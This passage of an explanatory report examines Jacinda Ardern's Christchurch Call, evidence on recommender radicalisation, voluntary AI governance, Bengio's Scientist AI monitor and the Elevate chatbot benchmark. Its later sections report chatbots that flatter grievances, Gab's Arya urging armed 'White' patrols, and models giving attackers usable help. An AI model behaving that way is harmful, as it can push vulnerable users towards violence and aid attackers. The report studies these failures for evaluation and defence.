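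OpenMined has since used the method outside social media, in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute tested a model without seeing its inner workings, and Anthropic didn't see the institute's test questions. The trial was a practice run, since the questions and the model, the old GPT-2, were already public.

### What happened to Twitter's part

Twitter had planned to let outsiders repeat its 2021 study of political amplification, but this test, the most relevant one, never produced a published result. In the original study, Huszár and colleagues used a long-running experiment that kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed, and compared them with users on the algorithmic feed to measure the algorithm's effect. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers found no evidence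 that it amplified the extremes more than moderates. An outside check would have been valuable because Twitter was studying its own algorithm.

Elon Musk bought Twitter five weeks after the Initiative's launch and soon fired the executive who had endorsed the Initiative, along with members of the ethics team. The entire team New Zealand had planned to work with disappeared, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022). Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter in the first phase but report no result, and OpenMined's list of deployments includes only Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The project therefore lost its only planned test based on a randomised experiment about politics.

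Ardern's terms of reference as envoy included a focus on the Initiative, but it is hard to find much that she did for it in that role. Her clearest contributions, the Cabinet funding and the launch, came while she was prime minister. Public Safety Canada's *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023* thanks her for bringing leaders and companies together. That may have helped to keep partners involved, but OpenMined's accounts of the tests don't credit her with a specific step. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes a wider research network as something participants still "would like" to build.

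### Do recommender systems push people towards extremism?

Most of the good evidence on this question comes from outside the Call, and it gives little support to the idea that recommendations routinely turn ordinary users into extremists. For a doctoral thesis, Tomkins let YouTube play one suggested video after another on test accounts. The content changed erratically, with little sign of steady movement towards radical politics. However, the test accounts didn't choose what to click, as real users do.

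Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist YouTube channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them. This is strong evidence against the rabbit-hole theory for YouTube in 2020. But YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote borderline material less often, so the findings don't rule out a rabbit-hole effect in the system that the Christchurch gunman used.

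In 2025, Liu and colleagues changed the recommendations themselves. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube's interface, and some received politically slanted suggestions. The suggestions affected what people watched but had limited effects on their opinions. Exposure was short, so the experiments don't show what months of slanted videos would do.

The best recent evidence for Ardern's view comes from X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues and began following conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. Conservative opinions aren't extremism, and the study found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Still, it supports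 Ardern's claim that these systems shape people's political environment, and it shows that they can also change some opinions.

None of these studies could rule out what worries Ardern most, that recommendations radicalise a very small share of users. If they radicalised one user in 100,000, an experiment with 9,000 people would most likely include nobody affected, but a platform with a billion users would have 10,000 such people. Finding them would take data from whole platforms over long periods. Her argument for access to such data is therefore stronger than her suggestion that algorithms radicalise.

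*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) found that independent auditors still face strong barriers to accessing data. The European Union requires large platforms to pay for outside audits, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that auditors used inconsistent approaches and lacked methods advanced enough to assess complex algorithms. Since October 2025, EU rules have also let approved researchers apply for internal data from the largest platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The companies can't simply refuse, as they could under the Call's project.

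## How does Ardern think AI should be governed?

Ardern wants governments, AI companies, academics and civil society to govern AI together, as the Christchurch Call's members try to do with terrorist content. She has said much less about what the rules should be. The Call's method works best where keeping a promise costs a company little, and holding back a powerful AI model would cost a company much more than blocking footage of a massacre.

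### The 2023 article

Ardern made her case in the *Washington Post* on 9 June 2023, two months after she became envoy. Ardern (2023), in *There's a model for governing AI*, wrote that AI had disrupted her plan to step back from public life. The month before, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft had all presented plans for governing the technology. She was more interested in who should make the rules, and how. Her argument, much of which NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI* quotes, goes roughly like this:

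1. She is "no AI expert" and won't argue over the details of oversight, but she knows from "bitter experience" how to develop it.
2. AI is changing too quickly for "any single regulatory fix". Solutions have to adapt, work across borders and anticipate problems.
3. There is "no time for open letters".
4. Governments can't do the job alone, so the people who develop AI must share the responsibility.
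5. The Call brought governments, companies and civil society together within two months of the attack, and it has produced results.
6. Collaboration is therefore "the only option", and the most useful thing the Call can contribute is "the model itself".

The first step is modest, but it makes the conclusion hard to assess, because the right method depends on what the rules have to do. Companies can share warnings about an attack through an informal network, but limiting how powerful a model may become might need inspectors.

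The second step is true but isn't enough to establish Ardern's conclusion. A law can set a goal and let a regulator update the technical standards, as happens with medicines and aircraft. Fast change is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a weaker reason to prefer voluntary agreements. Ardern's use of the word "single" does leave room for regulation as part of the answer.

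Ardern was probably thinking of the March 2023 letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The labs did not pause. Her impatience has some basis. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* criticised another open letter, whose signatories included AI company executives, for demanding action "without assigning a specific obligation to anyone". The Call does better, since each of its 25 commitments falls on governments, companies or both.

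Ardern's evidence that the Call works was weaker than she suggested. She credited its crisis protocols with enabling companies to stop the Buffalo livestream within two minutes, but Twitch cut that stream itself. Five months before the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes finished its first tests, she wrote that it was "enabling us to reveal more" about how AI and humans interact. Although the Call got signatures quickly, those tests came more than four years after companies had promised to review their algorithms, the commitment closest to AI.

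### The AI companies join

OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call at its Paris summit on 10 November 2023, along with the chat service Discord and the video site Vimeo. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* reported that governments and companies declared it "inevitable" that terrorists would weaponise advanced AI if there were no safeguards.

One worry was that generative AI would make hash-sharing ineffective, because the shared database has no hash for a newly generated image, and software can produce endless variations of an old one. Axios cited an estimate by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps platforms deal with terrorist content, that people were using AI to create about 5,000 pieces of it a week.

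Ardern called herself a "techno-pragmatist" and told Axios that AI would often spot extremist content faster and more reliably than human moderators, and would spare them from watching so much of it. She attributed some of the public's distrust of AI to social media companies, which had promised benefits and failed to protect people. She said the approach to social media had been "harm first, retrofit solutions later", and she welcomed the AI companies' openness. She also wanted to "crowd-source the red-teaming" of AI models, which means inviting many outsiders to look for ways to make a model misbehave.

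OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a statement at the time that the company's most important safety strategy was to "iteratively deploy our technology as it improves". This sounds a lot like the approach Ardern had just criticised. The argument for gradual releases is that they expose problems while they are still small, which is reasonable for harms that show up early and can be reversed.

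It is unclear how much the companies committed to by joining the Call. GZERO Media's *Call to crack down on terrorist content* says they agreed to "regular and transparent public reporting" but would face no real consequences for failing to comply. Axios found that members had virtually no reporting requirements, and that the Call's latest progress report covered only two companies, Google and Microsoft. The most likely explanation is that companies promise to report but nobody enforces the promise.

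The Call's commitments also fit chatbots badly, because they mostly concern material that users publish rather than when a company should report a private conversation. The person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that OpenAI did not contact local police about the potential threat, despite recommendations from its own safety team. OpenAI had belonged to the Call for over two years by then.

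### How far does the comparison hold?

The Call could rely on promises because companies had little to lose by keeping most of them. A social network doesn't lose users to a competitor by deleting a massacre video, and its advertisers would rather not appear beside one, so it has reason to delete the video whatever its competitors do. An AI company that delays a stronger model, however, may lose customers to one that doesn't. It might still agree to wait if the others waited too, but it would need a way to check that they had, and the Call has no inspections or penalties.

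Countries have the same problem. GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* argues that the United States and China each worry more about the other getting ahead in AI than about the risks of the technology. China is not a member of the Call, and joining would be awkward under the current terms, since members must commit to human rights and "a free, open and secure internet". Ardern told Axios that this complicates membership for some, but that non-democracies could apply the Call's standards without joining. That may be enough for removing videos, but an agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable models) would be much less useful without China.

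Governments also want to use AI themselves, whereas none of the Call's members wanted the Christchurch video to spread. *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Department of War pressed AI companies to allow wide military use of their systems before the war on Iran. Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance and lost out, while OpenAI agreed to broad "lawful" military uses. A government bargaining for fewer restrictions on its own use of AI is poorly placed to be a neutral host.

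The parties would also have to agree on what they are trying to prevent. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* points out that generative AI is a general-purpose tool whose uses are still emerging, and that the full capabilities of large models are difficult to understand. Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of a future AI system, so that it acts against their wishes and they can't stop it. Companies can remove copies of a livestreamed attack and prepare better for the next one, but if people lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI system, they might not get another chance.

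This is the main worry of critics who want binding law. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models only on a voluntary basis and couldn't protect the country if someone developed a superintelligent system. It recommends that Britain start by banning the development of such systems within its borders. That would bind British developers but not the American and Chinese companies that lead the field, so the ban would still need international agreement, and somebody would have to bring the parties together.

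### The case for voluntary agreements

The best argument for Ardern's approach is that it can begin without the agreement of unwilling governments. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised the European Union's "onerous international rules" and warned that restricting AI would paralyse a promising technology, according to the Institute of Directors' *The AI guardrails schism*. A binding treaty is unlikely while the United States takes that view. Companies can still make voluntary commitments, and legislators can later make the successful ones compulsory.

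The Institute of Directors, a New Zealand business body, also said the effort Ardern and Macron began after Christchurch had "largely fizzled out". This is too harsh, since the Call has a funded foundation that is still producing research. But Meta and Google stayed away from the 2023 summit, and a voluntary body can't do much about a company that loses interest.

Lensen and colleagues, four New Zealand academics, argue that the Christchurch Call showed how a small country can bring governments and technology companies together around shared standards, and they want New Zealand to do the same for AI. They report that nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the past year, while in another survey only a quarter thought current safeguards were sufficient. The government relies on existing laws rather than dedicated AI regulation. They propose working with like-minded countries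 to push companies towards watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated material), human oversight, bias audits and reporting on environmental impact.

Lensen and colleagues are right that New Zealand can bring people together. Watermarking and environmental reports are also relatively cheap, so companies might well agree to them. But they want human oversight to be "mandatory", which is impossible under a voluntary agreement, and their proposal would do little about the military uses they find so alarming.

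### What Ardern has said since

Ardern's later remarks about AI also express both hope and concern. In September 2023, at an event GZERO Media ran with Microsoft, she said AI might improve content moderation but might also expand the disinformation that contributes to radicalisation, according to GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call*. At the 2025 Paris Peace Forum, she again said AI could both disrupt and increase radicalisation, and added that "smaller operators" needed access to protective tools, GZERO Media reported. Such access matters in practice because a single site that was slow to act let a copy of the Buffalo video reach millions of people.

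The Call has since looked into using AI for such interventions. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Call was in talks with ThroughLine, a company that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users at risk of self-harm or domestic violence to crisis support. ThroughLine would develop a chatbot for people drawn to extremism, with guidance from the Call.

At a 2025 conference held by Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, Ardern also encouraged workers to see AI as an opportunity. TechRadar's *Former New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern says we should reframe how* paraphrased her view that jobs "will be redefined rather than wiped out completely". She thought workers' fears came partly from earlier changes that had failed them, and that governments could help with retraining and income insurance.

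Income insurance was not in force in New Zealand when Ardern spoke, though TechRadar presented it as an existing initiative. Her government had proposed a scheme for people who lost their jobs, but Hipkins shelved it soon after he replaced her. The article's reassurance that AI agents still need "plenty of human input", apparently the reporter's own, is also out of date. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress doesn't refute Ardern, since a job can survive after AI takes over many of its tasks, but it makes her optimism harder to accept without the safety net she recommended.

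Ardern made her most recent significant statement on AI in March 2026, when she joined the Global Advisory Council of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety non-profit. LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) quotes her describing the way people often treat progress and safety as alternatives as a "false debate".

Bengio's main idea for making AI both safe and highly capable is Scientist AI, a system that tries to understand the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. It could also supervise AI agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block it if the probability was too high. This supervision only helps if the estimates are accurate and developers agree to use them.

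If LawZero succeeds, Ardern will be right that people can have much of the benefit of AI without the danger. For now, the choice she calls false is sometimes real, because a company that spends another three months testing a model releases it three months later. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* notes that Bengio himself signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He evidently thinks some advances should wait. Ardern's statement for LawZero takes no position on slowing AI development, and it predates the main calls to do so in 2026.

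Ardern joined Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, on the council, and her seat is unpaid. LawZero also has a board of six, which oversees strategy with the council. Their priorities for the first year were fundraising, access to computing power and a larger international presence. Ardern can help with introductions and publicity, much as she did for the Call, but we can infer little from the appointment about her views on Bengio's technical ideas.

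### Testing chatbots for radicalisation

The Christchurch Call Foundation, whose patron is Ardern, has started testing AI systems with Elevate, a benchmark it developed with Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the Foundation, told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that most existing safety work focused on whether a chatbot would help someone plan an attack, make propaganda or develop weapons. Her team wanted to know what chatbots do earlier, while a person's motivation is still forming. They suspected that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, might strengthen a user's grievance.

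Windeler and Rice describe three stages:

1. **Scenarios.** The developers write messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send. They base these on public evidence about extremists, and a panel checks that they are realistic. The panel includes people who work with those leaving extremist movements.
2. **Conversations.** A simulated user talks to the chatbot over several turns, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.
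3. **Evaluations.** Judges score the chatbot's replies against a rubric, or list of criteria. The developers also planned to compare AI judges with human ones, relying on experts to validate the results.

In some scenarios, the user asks for information, perhaps about how a past attacker chose his targets, and the chatbot has to recognise the risk and withhold all or part of the answer. In the others, the user expresses a grievance, for instance that immigrants have ruined his town and nobody will act, and the chatbot has to avoid pushing him further towards an extremist ideology.

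The Foundation tested 11 chatbots and counted a conversation as a failure if most of the judges said the chatbot had failed. Rice told Jankowicz that the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where venting becomes dangerous. Majority voting is a sensible way to handle that disagreement, but the result doesn't show how divided the judges were. With five judges, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote would both count as one failure, although the conversation with the 3–2 vote might be a harmless one that three people disliked.

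Elevate has a big advantage over the Call's work on recommender systems because outsiders can test a chatbot by talking to it, while the researchers who studied LinkedIn and Dailymotion needed each company's approval for every question. But Elevate's users are simulated and can't be radicalised, so the benchmark measures only what chatbots write. Finding out how often real users have such conversations, or what happens to them afterwards, would still require the companies' data. Platforms from the Call's community also took part in the workshops that shaped the rubric, which is a possible conflict of interest.

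Other groups have found serious failures with similar tests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, examined how chatbots respond as users move from curiosity and grievance towards extremist beliefs. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* recounts that Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, told a user worried about crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of "trusted White men". Nomi, a companion chatbot, gave up defending feminism after ten exchanges. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that 27 models, tested on requests that would help an attacker, gave usable help in about a third of their responses. Models stripped of their safety controls complied almost every time. An agreement among leading AI companies would have little effect on these models, because anyone with a copy can run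 them.

The Foundation's other major AI publication of late 2026 is a joint report with the VOX-Pol Institute, which researches online extremism. The report covers jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and "nihilistic" networks. Its main conclusion, according to VOX-Pol (2026), is that one-size-fits-all safety evaluations will miss much of the danger because different groups use the same AI tools in different ways.

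For example, VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) describes jihadists who keep gore and human faces out of their images, and who use interior-design software to generate luxurious rooms with a propaganda video playing on the television. Extreme-right users prefer jokes, such as pictures of the Christchurch gunman riding a child's pink bicycle. Such images often include the number of people he murdered. A filter that looks for violence could miss all of these images.

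Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), who worked on the report, recommend that AI developers test for the habits of specific groups and publish how they tested. They also want AI labs and social media companies to warn each other about new extremist uses of AI. Ardern's method suits the second proposal well, because each company gains from the warnings it receives and loses little by sending its own.
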